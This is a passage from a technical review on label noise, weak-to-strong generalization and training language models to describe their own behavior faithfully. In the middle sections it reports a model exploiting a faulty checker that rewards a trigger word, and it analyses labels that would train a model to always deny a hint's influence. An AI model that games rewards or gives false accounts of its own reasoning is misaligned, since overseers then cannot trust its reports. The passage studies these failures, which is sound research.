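Many of these students also learned their supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had learned how the supervisor tends to err and applied this to new questions. Repeated exposure to the same false labels can't explain the fall, because the student had seen each one at most once. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true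 labels.

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters by making several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model's labels. In one set, they flipped the labels for random examples. In others, they flipped the labels for the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the questions on which a strong model was most confidently correct.

Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were the weak model's own, students often improved at first and then began to reproduce them. They learned the errors on the longest prompts much faster still, because a model can easily detect prompt length.

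Another experiment separated the two extremes more cleanly. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal representation of science questions in a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. When the same number of errors were random instead, the student clearly outperformed its labels. When the researchers added random errors to labels that the student could copy, it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

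They also made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, the PGR had risen to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here it reached only 0.046, with a margin of 0.108.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of a given supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspected that models are poor at imitating other models, but warned that future models might be much better at imitating people, whose writing fills their training data.

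### What later work found

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but students still learn their supervisors' errors in more recent work. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. On the GSM8K math problems, the larger model recovered only 7% of the gap. When they sampled ten answers per question from the smaller model and trained only on questions where its answers were consistent, the figure rose to 99%, although the whole gap was less than six points of accuracy.

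Stricter filtering eventually made the results worse because it removed hard questions. On a second math benchmark, the average difficulty of the questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Shi and colleagues got better results by having the improved student answer the discarded questions and adding its most consistent answers to the training set. Their filter relies on the supervisor being less consistent when it is wrong, so it can't remove a mistake that the supervisor makes every time.

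Consistent errors can do even more harm in reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger word "python". Training collapsed when the checker made this error every time. When it made the error 80% of the time, progress was much slower but training did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the flaw and trained almost normally. The lower rates also meant fewer false rewards, so consistency wasn't the only thing that changed.

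*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) kept half the material false and varied the number of rules that produced it. With one false rule, small models preferred the correct completion to a false one in 47% of pairs, which is close to chance. With ten rules, they did so in 90%. But the total probability of the correct completion fell from about 48% to 39%, so the variety of errors had divided the remaining probability among more false answers without making the truth more probable overall. This division still helps a model that always gives its most probable reply.

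Random errors aren't always the least harmful, though. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared model-generated labels with randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy by putting many labeled examples into a Llama model's prompt. The generated labels always worked better, and the researchers suspected that this was because they fitted the model's own understanding of the task. The experiment didn't change the model's weights, and it tested how well the labels brought out knowledge the model already had.

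### When copying one mistake causes others

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) asked what stops a student model from copying its labeler. Their main example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule wrongly labels "I expected something horrible and loved it" as negative.

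A student corrects its teacher's mistakes when copying them would cause it to make others. A student that only counts words can match every label, including the wrong ones, by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that represents the meaning of a whole review will tend to treat paraphrases alike. If it copies the mistake on the review above, it will also be wrong about similar reviews that have correct labels, which raises its training loss.

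For examples that share the same true answer, the bound is:

true error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] × b + d + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of false labels, which must be below one-half. The student disagrees with its labels on a share d of the examples. On a share b it is unstable, meaning it gives different answers to close neighbors such as paraphrases. The number c measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the mislabeled ones. If the student is right and stable on a large enough share x of the correctly labeled examples, the neighbors of those examples include at least a share c × x of the mislabeled ones.

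In words, the student's true error is at most its disagreement with the labels, plus the labels' own error rate, plus a term for unstable answers, minus a term for neighbors. The last term allows the student to be more accurate than its labels.

Take 100 questions with the same true answer, 20 of them mislabeled, and let c be 0.9. Suppose the student is stable everywhere and right on the 80 correctly labeled questions. These have at least 18 of the 20 mislabeled questions as neighbors. The student gives neighbors the same answer, so it is right on those 18 as well and disagrees with their labels. If it copies the other two labels, then:

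true error ≤ 0 + 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.11

The bound guarantees at most 11 errors, compared with 20 in the labels. A direct count gives only two errors. The bound is higher because it also has to cover less favorable cases. The theorem also limits d and b together, here to 33.5% of the questions. If c were 0, the student could match all 100 labels without contradicting itself, and the bound would be 20 errors.

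Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews with a student based on sentence meanings. Among negative reviews, 11% of the labels were wrong and the measured c was 0.85. The student was wrong on 4% of them in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong and c was 0.50. The student was wrong on 35% of these, slightly more than its labels.

A student can fit every one of its teacher's mistakes in training without repeating such mistakes on new examples. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied an idealized student that fits every label from a teacher whose accuracy is barely better than chance. The student does no better than chance on new examples when it has too few labels, but its error approaches zero when it has enough, because its features represent the true pattern more strongly than the teacher's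 do. The labels must still contain some information about the truth.

For a linear student, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed exactly which errors carry over. They divided the labeler's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + the part of the labeler's error it can represent

The other part disappears during training. In one example, the labelers had an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error was 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data, however plentiful, can fail to distinguish such situations, so the developer needs some labels known to be true.

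The student may also know something the labeler doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70%. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved in a simple model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its own earlier training. For a model learning to describe itself, an obvious source of such knowledge is the computation that produces its answers. Whether the model learns to use that source depends partly on how easily it can fit the labels by other means.

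### A labeler who always denies influence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that contain a hint, and the hint changes its answer on 300 of them. One labeler always writes "the hint had no influence", which is false for those 300. Another tries to write the truth but mislabels a random 30% of the questions where the hint changed the answer and a random 30% of the rest, which also produces 300 false labels.

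| | Always denies influence | Errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| True labels where the hint mattered | 0 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| True labels where it didn't | 700 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Loss of a truthful model that is 70% confident | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Lowest loss of a model that treats every question alike | 0 | 0.68 |

The truthful model has the same loss with both labelers because they make the same number of mistakes. When the mistakes are random, a model that treats every question alike has a higher loss than the truthful model, so training favors telling the two kinds of question apart. A model could do much better than the truthful one only by memorizing individual labels. When the labeler always denies influence, a model can reach zero loss by giving the same denial every time, and any truthful report of influence raises its loss.

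The condition from Lang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Random errors affect 30% of the labels where the hint mattered, so each mislabeled question can have correctly labeled neighbors. Constant denial makes every label in this group false, which exceeds the limit of one-half and leaves the student with no correct examples of influence.

A developer could easily miss the problem. A model that learned to deny all influence would score 100% against new labels from the same labeler and 70% against the truth. Yet it would miss every case in which the hint mattered. It might still compute the hint's effect internally, but its labels would have trained it never to report it.

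Guo and colleagues came closest to this situation in their work on refusals, in which Qwen never learned to give the one reply that was very rare in its labels. Those labels were true, so the result shows only how readily a model adopts the dominant reply.

A program that runs the model with and without the hint won't label every answer as unaffected by the hint if the hint changes some of them. Someone who reads only the model's answers might, because the letter "B" doesn't show whether a hint influenced it. Labels taken from a model's own flattering self-descriptions could have the same flaw. A labeler might also describe most influences correctly but never acknowledge flattery. Then 95% of the labels could be true, and the model would still learn a false description of how it responds to praise.

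### Which label errors are most dangerous

Random errors are usually the least dangerous of the four kinds, because they give the model no rule to apply to new questions.

Stale labels do follow a rule, but it is hard to learn because the model has to keep a record of its old behavior alongside its new behavior. Stale labels are more dangerous when they cluster on one topic, as in the earlier example about law questions.

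How easy borrowed labels are to imitate depends on how easy it is to imitate the model they describe. Qwen did not simply adopt Llama's answers when it learned from Llama's labels. But if the other model never followed hints, all its labels would be "would not change". Those labels would be true of that model, but they would train a model that does follow hints to always deny it.

A labeler's consistent mistakes are the most dangerous, especially when they depend on something obvious in the prompt, such as its length or topic.

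No published experiment appears to have tested this ranking by varying the kind of error in self-report labels at a fixed error rate. When Guo and colleagues controlled the share of false labels directly, they chose the false replies at random. Their Llama labels changed both the source and the number of errors.

The hint task could test the imitation account directly. Researchers could train three models, each with 30% of its labels false. The false labels would be placed at random for the first model and on the longest questions for the second, and for the third they would deny the hint's influence throughout certain subjects. Researchers would then grade each model against its own behavior, with a separate score for questions where the hint mattered. If the imitation account is right, the third model should deny the hint's influence on new questions in those subjects even when the hint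 changes its answer. If it instead reports the change, its reports must depend on something other than the labels.

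## How closely the labels must match the behavior

The four views disagree about what false labels do to a model, so it helps to vary how many labels are false and see when the model's reports stop matching its behavior. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that correct labels cannot be reused for other models or later training steps, because a faithful explanation depends on how the particular model makes its decisions. It therefore uses reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the model's own behavior at each step.

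Guo and colleagues propose a looser requirement. They hypothesize that introspective coupling depends on label-self agreement, the share of training labels that are true of the current model. An old label, or one made from another model, would do no harm as long as it accurately described the model being trained. They tested this on the hint task in three ways. They changed how far the model could drift from its labels, set the share of true labels directly, and replaced Qwen's labels with Llama's.

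### A very small penalty is enough

In the first experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the original model's labels and varied λ, the weight of the behavior penalty, across five orders of magnitude. The Self score rose above the Orig score at about λ = 0.005, and the gap stayed roughly the same at larger weights. Behavioral Match with the original model rose sharply at about the same weight.

With a weight of 0.005, the penalty adds very little to the loss. A divergence of 0.19 from the original answers would add about 0.001, while a single label to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The penalty probably works at this size because little in the training favors changing the ordinary answers. The labels reward certain reports, and the ordinary answers drift mainly as a side effect, so a small penalty can keep most of them from changing.

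It can't hold all of them. A gap requires drift, so some drift must have remained on the held-out questions even at the larger weights.

This result counts against the imitation account, which predicts that the Orig score should lead at every weight. It is consistent with the other three accounts. It doesn't show why the penalty helps. The labels came from the original model, so keeping the behavior close to the original's also kept the labels true, and either effect could explain the benefit.

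### Setting the share of true labels

To separate the two, Guo and colleagues made new labels at every training step. For each question, they gave the model a label that was true of its current behavior with probability ν (nu), and otherwise a random false one. Label-self agreement therefore equaled ν, which the researchers chose. The penalty still pulled the ordinary answers toward the original model's.

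The Self score was higher than the Orig score with ν at 0.7 or above, but both scores collapsed at 0.6 and below. Behavioral Match stayed near 50% throughout, so the models that reported well had drifted as far from the original as the models that reported badly, and distance from the original can't explain the difference.

The successes are weaker evidence than they appear. In the main experiment, the reports had to depart from their labels to match the current model better. Here, at least 70% of the labels were true of the current model's behavior and fewer were true of the original's, so a model that only imitated its labels would also have a higher Self score than Orig score. All four views predict this result, but the collapse is harder to explain.

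### Training Qwen on Llama's labels

In the third experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced varying shares of Qwen's labels with Llama's, while the penalty still kept Qwen's ordinary answers close to the original Qwen's. The two sets of labels matched on only 53% of questions. At every mixture, the trained model's reports matched its own behavior better than they matched the original Qwen's or Llama's. The Self score fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's.

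The training did not turn Qwen into Llama. At every mixture, its behavior matched the original Qwen's on about 80% of questions and Llama's on about 55%. These figures give a rough estimate of label-self agreement, because when two models behave the same way on a question, any label true of one is true of the other:

label-self agreement ≥ 0.80 × (1 − α) + 0.55 × α = 0.80 − 0.25α

The true value is probably only a little higher. A hint that changes an answer usually changes it to the hinted letter, so two models seldom share a label while behaving differently. By this estimate, agreement drops below 0.7 when Llama supplies about 40% of the labels, and to about 0.55 when it supplies them all. If 0.7 were a general requirement, the reports should have collapsed well before Llama supplied all the labels.

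A perfect imitator of Llama would have described the trained Qwen correctly on about 55% of questions, but the trained Qwen described itself correctly on 69%. Even if it was right on every question where Llama's label would have been true, it must also have been right on about 14 of every 45 where that label would have been false, or 31%. A random choice among the other seven replies would be right 14% of the time. If the trained Qwen was right on only 90% of the questions where Llama's label would have been true, it must have been right on about 43% of the rest.

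The imitation account therefore fails here too. Shared computation explains the result most directly, though smoothing remains possible.

Guo and colleagues take the result as support for their hypothesis and suggest that "behaviorally similar models" could share labels. But Qwen and Llama are only loosely similar if nearly half of their labels differ. By the standard of the relabeling experiment, the result is evidence against the hypothesis.

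### Why 0.7 is not a limit of information

When errors on the hint task are random, the true reply remains the most common label as long as more than one label in eight is true. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds the same threshold for an ideal classifier. The classifier's accuracy on clean data drops by half when (c − 1)/c of the labels are wrong, where c is the number of classes. This share is 87.5% for eight classes and 99.9% for a thousand.

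Nothing special happens to the labels between 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose the false labels fall evenly on the seven other replies. A set of labels with a share ν true is then equivalent to a mixture of perfectly correct labels and labels drawn blindly from all eight replies, in which the correct part is

informative share = ν − (1 − ν)/7 = (8ν − 1)/7

The informative share of the labels is 66% at ν = 0.7 and 54% at ν = 0.6. At ν = 0.6, 100 labels are equivalent to 54 correct labels and 46 random ones, about six of which are correct by chance. The informative share declines steadily as ν falls, reaching zero only at ν = 0.125.

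Reinforcement learning has a sharp transition of its own, but in a different place. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in which an unreliable checker rewards answers. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, then

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

J = share of good answers rewarded − share of bad answers rewarded

η sets the speed of learning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when it is negative. If a checker rewarded each report that matched a noisy label on the hint task, it would reward a true report with probability ν and any particular false one with probability (1 − ν)/7. J would then equal the informative share. At ν = 0.6, J would be 0.54, far above the transition at zero, so learning should be slower but still succeed. Guo and colleagues trained on labels rather than rewards,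 so the formula is only a guide to their results.

In other experiments, label errors did less damage. In the arithmetic tests in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, random errors in 20% or 50% of the rewards for right or wrong answers delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. It was 86.9% accurate after training on 2,818 examples with clean labels. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Each noise level had a single run, but the 8.7-point loss is modest given that scores on the hint task collapsed with the same share of true labels, 60%.

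### Sampling or taking the top answer

A model's score also depends on temperature, a setting that affects how the model chooses its reply. At a temperature of 1, the model draws a reply at random according to its probabilities. At lower temperatures it favors the more probable replies, and at 0 it always gives the most probable one.

*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can't outperform the best of several experts if it samples from the same mix of answers they give. The model can outperform the best expert at a low enough temperature, provided its top answers are better than that expert's. Taking the top answer works like a majority vote, in which the answer the experts share gets more votes than any of their scattered mistakes.

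In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, on statements that 100 simulated experts made about invented people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. The model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it gave its most likely answers, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

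The table applies this to the relabeling experiment, for an ideal model that learns the label proportions exactly and can always identify its own behavior.

| Labels true of the current model | Labels giving each false reply | Self score when sampling | Self score with top answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.3% | 70% | 100% |
| 60% | 5.7% | 60% | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

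Neither rule produces a collapse between 70% and 60%, since the score falls by ten points with sampling and stays the same with top answers. The gap between the Self and Orig scores should also remain. If the correct reply is the same for the original and current models on half the questions, a sampling model at ν = 0.6 would have a Self score of 60% and an Orig score of about 33%. Something must have kept the model whose scores collapsed from learning the labels properly, because copying their errors in proportion would still have left its Self score well above its Orig score.

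Guo and colleagues describe both reports and ordinary answers as samples from the model's probabilities, but they do not give a temperature or say whether they took the top answer. Neither sampling nor taking the top answer explains the collapse, but the choice matters more for their observation that random false labels did little damage at their usual learning rate, even when most labels were false. If the model had learned the label proportions and its answers were sampled, its accuracy would have fallen in proportion to ν. Either they used something close to top answers, or the model's probabilities did not yet match the label proportions.

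Khan and Misri found that in every run with noisy labels, their model's average confidence was lower than its accuracy, so it often chose the right option while giving it a fairly low probability. Sampling answers from such a model would give lower accuracy than always taking its top answer, the one it rates most probable. An evaluator who compared a sampled score from one self-report project with a top-answer score from another could mistake the effect of sampling for a difference in self-knowledge.

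### Why similar shares of false labels had different effects

The relabeling and Llama experiments differed in more than the origin of their false labels.

| | Relabeling at ν = 0.6 | All labels from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Labels true of the current model | 60% | about 55% |
| False labels | random, new at every step | Llama's answers, fixed |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Behavioral Match with original Qwen | about 50% | about 80% |
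| Result | both scores collapsed | Self score of 69%, still ahead |

The learning rate is the most likely reason for the collapse. The relabeling experiment used five times the usual rate, a level at which noise clearly did damage, while the Llama experiment used the usual rate. This difference alone may explain why the two results conflict, and the 0.7 threshold may apply only at the higher rate.

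Earlier work on noisy labels supports this explanation. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that networks could learn despite very high shares of random labels if they had enough correct ones. But the noise made each batch of examples behave like a smaller one. Random labels push the weights in different directions, and these pushes cancel over many examples but only partly within a single batch. What remains moves the weights in an arbitrary direction, and a higher learning rate makes this movement larger. On CIFAR-10, training at the best learning rate for clean labels became unstable when the researchers added noise. Larger batches and lower learning rates helped.

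Instability of this kind could cause a sudden failure even though the information in the labels declines smoothly. Training would recover from the disturbances until they became too large for later steps to repair. Repeating the relabeling experiment at the high learning rate with much larger batches would test this. If the threshold then moved well below 0.7, it would be a property of the optimization rather than of self-reports.

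Another possibility is that random errors do more damage than Llama's because Llama's false labels are often partly right. In Li and colleagues' training data, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 67% of questions but Llama's on only 37%. So on at least 30% of questions, one model's answer changed and the other's didn't, though the different wording of their hints may explain some of this. On such a question, a Llama label that is wrong about the change may still give Qwen's letter, while only one of the seven replies available for a random false label has the right letter.

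But if this argument is right, random errors should do more harm at every learning rate, and at the usual rate they seem to do less. Random false labels did little damage there, while Llama's labels lowered the Self score by 19 points. Other studies have also found patterned errors to be worse. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of labels with the option their model was most likely to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from the same number of random errors. They chose the confusable options using the test questions, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, their result agrees with Burns and colleagues, who found that students remove random errors more easily than errors they can imitate.

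Changing the labels during training, instead of keeping them fixed, could also help or hurt. Guo and colleagues drew new false labels at every step, so the model couldn't memorize them. On the noise-filtering account, random errors eventually become harmful because the model memorizes them, so redrawing the labels should have protected it. The collapse is therefore a problem for that account unless the learning rate caused it. The true labels also changed, because each step could alter the behavior that the next labels described. At a high learning rate, the model's behavior may have changed too fast for its reports to keep up. The steady Behavioral Match doesn't rule this out, because a model's answers can keep changing while staying equally far from its original ones.

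Two runs at the usual learning rate provide a closer comparison. In the run without the behavior penalty, the original model's labels were still true of the current model on about 54% of questions or slightly more. In the run on Llama's labels, an estimated 55% or so were true of the model being trained. Yet the first model's reports matched the original model's behavior better than its own, while the second model's reports matched its own behavior better than Llama's. The share of true labels therefore can't explain the difference.

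The behavior that the false labels described may explain more. Qwen began training with the computation that produced the original model's behavior, so it could probably learn to describe that behavior fairly easily, even after its answers had changed. Llama's behavior was much harder for it to learn. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen to describe Llama, its reports matched Llama on only 56.7% of questions, compared with 83.4% when it described itself. This fits the imitation account's claim that a false label is more dangerous when the model can reproduce it more easily. It also fits the shared computation account, because a model that can't easily imitate its labels can still reuse its own answers.

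Only the run on Llama's labels used the penalty, so the comparison isn't clean. The penalty may help in some way other than keeping labels true, perhaps by preserving the steps that produce the ordinary answers so that the reports can still use them. Training Qwen on Llama's labels without the penalty would help settle this. If the reports still matched Qwen's own behavior best, the source of the false labels would matter more than the penalty.

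In the longer version of their paper, Guo and colleagues call label-self agreement "an important factor" and their account of when coupling emerges "incomplete". This is closer to the evidence than the abstract for their ICML presentation, which says coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behavior. That claim is too strong given the Llama result and a test with fixed labels in which higher learning rates increased both the drift and the gap.

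## How training length, learning rate and adapter size change the result

Changing the share of true labels did not settle which account is right, partly because the experiments used different learning rates. Varying the training settings provides a separate test, because the accounts make different predictions about what happens as training continues. Noise filtering predicts that the Self score will lead early, but that its lead will shrink once the model memorizes its stale labels. Shared computation predicts that the Self score's lead will grow as training connects the reports to the model's answers. Imitation predicts that the Orig score will lead by a growing margin.

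### What changed first

Guo and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B during training on the hint task, once with the behavior penalty and once without. At every batch, they recorded whether the model still gave the same answers as the original model, whether its report matched the label, and whether its report matched its current behavior.

Without the penalty, behavior changed sharply during the first 1,000 steps, but the reports did not follow. As agreement with the original model's answers fell to about 54%, the Orig score's lead over the Self score grew. Noise filtering does not explain this well, because it predicts at least an early period in which the reports match the new behavior better than the original behavior.

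With the penalty, agreement settled near 86%. The Self and Orig scores stayed close throughout, but the Self score gradually pulled ahead and was still higher at the end of the run. Shared computation predicts this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the gap, D × (s − o), has to start at zero and can grow just because D, the size of the disagreement subset, is growing. Only growth after the behavior had settled would show that the reports were getting better at matching it.

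The run may also have been too short for memorization. In the digit experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes, the network did not start memorizing wrong labels until about the tenth pass through its data. Training Qwen for many more passes would show whether it eventually memorizes the labels it was given.

### Why held-out scores can't show memorization

Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, measured memorization directly:

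memorization ratio = mislabeled training examples given their wrong label / all mislabeled training examples

If 14% of Qwen's roughly 12,600 training labels are stale, about 1,760 are false. A model that repeats 440 of them has a memorization ratio of 25%. Calculating this ratio requires the training questions and a record of which labels are false. Held-out questions can't be used because they have no training labels to memorize. A model could describe its behavior on new questions accurately and still repeat every stale label it was trained on.

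A model can memorize all or nearly all of its wrong labels and still score well on held-out problems. In *Reason to Rote*, 5% of the 40,000 training sums were wrong. By the end of training, the addition model reproduced nearly all of both the correct and the wrong labels, and it answered nearly all new problems correctly. Liu and Lu found that once their networks were large enough to fit every wrong label, making them even larger tended to raise accuracy on new sums.

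*Reason to Rote* also examined what the model computed on problems for which it had memorized wrong sums. Partway through the network, the researchers could read off the first digit of the correct sum about half the time and the memorized digit only about 10% of the time. By the final layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. Similarly, a self-reporting model could compute its current behavior and then output an outdated label, though only on questions it had trained on.

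The training curves are more informative here than the held-out scores because they come from training questions. If the Self score is above the Orig score on those questions, the model's reports matched its behavior more often than they matched the label in cases where the label was stale. Every batch is new on the first pass, though, so only later passes can reveal memorization. A direct check would be to ask the finished model the questions with stale labels again and count how often it repeats the label.

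### Higher learning rates widen the gap

Guo and colleagues repeated the hint experiment at six learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, with the penalty in place. At the lowest rate there was no gap. At their usual rate of 0.00001, the reports were generally most accurate. Above that, the model's behavior drifted further from the original's as the rate rose, and both scores fell, but the Orig score fell faster, so the gap widened.

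They present this as evidence against their own hypothesis. If the Self score's lead depends on the labels staying true of the current model, the lead should shrink when the behavior moves far from the labels, but it grew.

The sweep shows that the reports went on favoring the current behavior when many more labels were stale. The wider gap does not show that they followed that behavior more closely, because the gap also depends on how often the current and original models disagree. Suppose that on the disagreement subset, reports match the current model 79% of the time and the original 15% of the time. If the subset is 15% of all questions, the gap across all questions is 9.6 points. If the subset grows to 40% and the match rates worsen to 65% and 25%, the gap widens to 16 points.

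The Orig score also stayed close to Behavioral Match with the original model (78.5% and about 80% at the usual learning rate). A model that described only its own behavior would produce roughly this result, because its reports would match the original model's labels mainly where its behavior had not changed.

Guo and colleagues speculate that large steps may push training to route the reports through the computation that already produces the answers, but they have not tested this. Another possible explanation, based on older work with image classifiers, is that large steps filter out noise, because fitting a single wrong label probably takes small, precise adjustments that large steps keep undoing. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) trained a network on mislabeled photographs for 120 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.02, accuracy on new photographs rose early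 and then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. At 0.2, it stayed high. Lin and Bradic trained a network to tell cats from dogs with 20% of the labels wrong, and memorization surged when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 75.

Studies of language models suggest that higher learning rates promote memorization, the opposite of the pattern in these classifiers. If Qwen behaved like the classifiers, a higher rate would protect it from memorizing stale labels and so preserve the Self score's lead. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on math solutions and found that it memorized them earlier at higher rates. At a very low rate, it still got fewer than 70% of its training problems right after ten epochs. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models leak private training text, also found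 the least memorization at the smallest rate. Less training doesn't explain this, because a 70-million-parameter model trained on essays took nine or ten epochs to reach its best validation result at the smallest rate, compared with three to five at higher rates.

Neither of these studies used false labels, so they are only indirect evidence about stale labels. They may disagree with the image studies because the learning rates covered different ranges. A rate of 0.2 may be too high for the network to settle, while fine-tuning rates may be low enough that raising them only moves the model further in the same number of steps. Both of Qwen's scores dropped at the highest rates, which suggests that training became less stable, so those rates may still have given some protection from memorization.

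The result at the lowest rate is harder to explain by noise filtering. If a low rate limits memorization in language models, it should have favored the Self score, yet the gap disappeared. But the behavior also drifted less at that rate, so fewer questions could show a gap, and halving the usual rate may have the same effect as halving the amount of training. Training at the lowest rate for twice as many steps would separate these possibilities. If a gap then appeared, the amount of training would matter more than the size of each step.

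Ruan and colleagues also show why accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. They compared a checkpoint from epoch 3 with one from epoch 10, which had memorized much more.

| | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K math problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Average accuracy with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on less familiar problem sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |

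The later checkpoint did slightly better on the ordinary test but worse when the wording or kind of problem changed. Self-report training with a fixed template could hide the same weakness.

### Wider adapters bring the effect back

In another sweep, Guo and colleagues froze Qwen's weights and trained low-rank adapters at six ranks. The gap was absent or slightly negative at ranks 32, 64 and 80, appeared at rank 96, and grew steadily through 128 and 256. The model's behavior drifted at every rank, though less than with full fine-tuning, so a lack of drift can't explain why the gap didn't appear at the three lowest ranks.

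Noise filtering predicts the opposite. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a limit on what an adapter can memorize. An adapter of rank r for a table of d by k numbers has

r × (d + k − r)

numbers that can vary independently. Once the training examples clearly outnumber them, there are sets of labels the adapter can't fit. In Steele's experiments on sorting news stories by topic, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the wrong labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 nearly could with 40% of the labels wrong. Higher ranks also began memorizing sooner.

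However, Steele's limit is too loose to matter for Qwen. At rank 32, an adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 32 × 8,160 = 261,120 independent numbers, about 20 times the number of training labels. By this count, even the narrow adapters had more than enough capacity to memorize the labels.

The learning rate may be part of the reason the narrow adapters failed. Adapters usually change a table of weights W as follows:

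new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

A and B are the two thin tables, and α is a scaling factor. The product of A and B is a sum of r pieces. When α stays fixed, dividing by r turns that sum into an average, and *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that early training then looks almost the same at every rank r. Guo and colleagues instead set α equal to r. In the usual formula this cancels the division, so an adapter with a higher rank makes a larger change at the same learning rate.

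Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the adapter's rank, when the multiplier is fixed at 1, A starts random and B starts at zero. Going from rank 32 to rank 256 therefore lowers the best rate by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If Guo and colleagues used one learning rate for all six ranks, their widest adapter trained at a rate 2.8 times higher, relative to its best, than their narrowest. In that case, their adapter sweep also varied the effective learning rate. Its gap was larger at the higher effective rate, as in the learning-rate sweep.

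Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If the adapters on Qwen were trained at 0.00001, the rate that worked best for full fine-tuning, the smaller ones may have failed for the same reason that training failed at the lowest rate in the other sweep. But the effective learning rate changes by only about 10% between rank 80 and rank 96, so it could explain a gradual trend better than a sharp threshold. Repeating the sweep with the best learning rate for each rank would show whether adapter size matters on its own.

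### When following the behavior misleads the user

Another study shows models' reports moving toward their behavior even though all the labels were correct. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing.

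Each label was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. A probe, a small added readout, turned the trained model's internal activations into a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers used adapters only for this prediction and took the answers from the original model, without adapters, so training could not make the labels outdated.

They compared the confidence with the labels and with the consistency of the model's answers, which depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are:

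consistency = 1 − H / log M

H = −Σ p × log p

M is the number of options, and the sum runs over the probability p of each one. Consistency is 1 when a model always picks the same option and 0 when it picks at random.

| Probabilities of four options, correct one first | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

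The first two rows have the same consistency, but one model is almost always right and the other almost always wrong.

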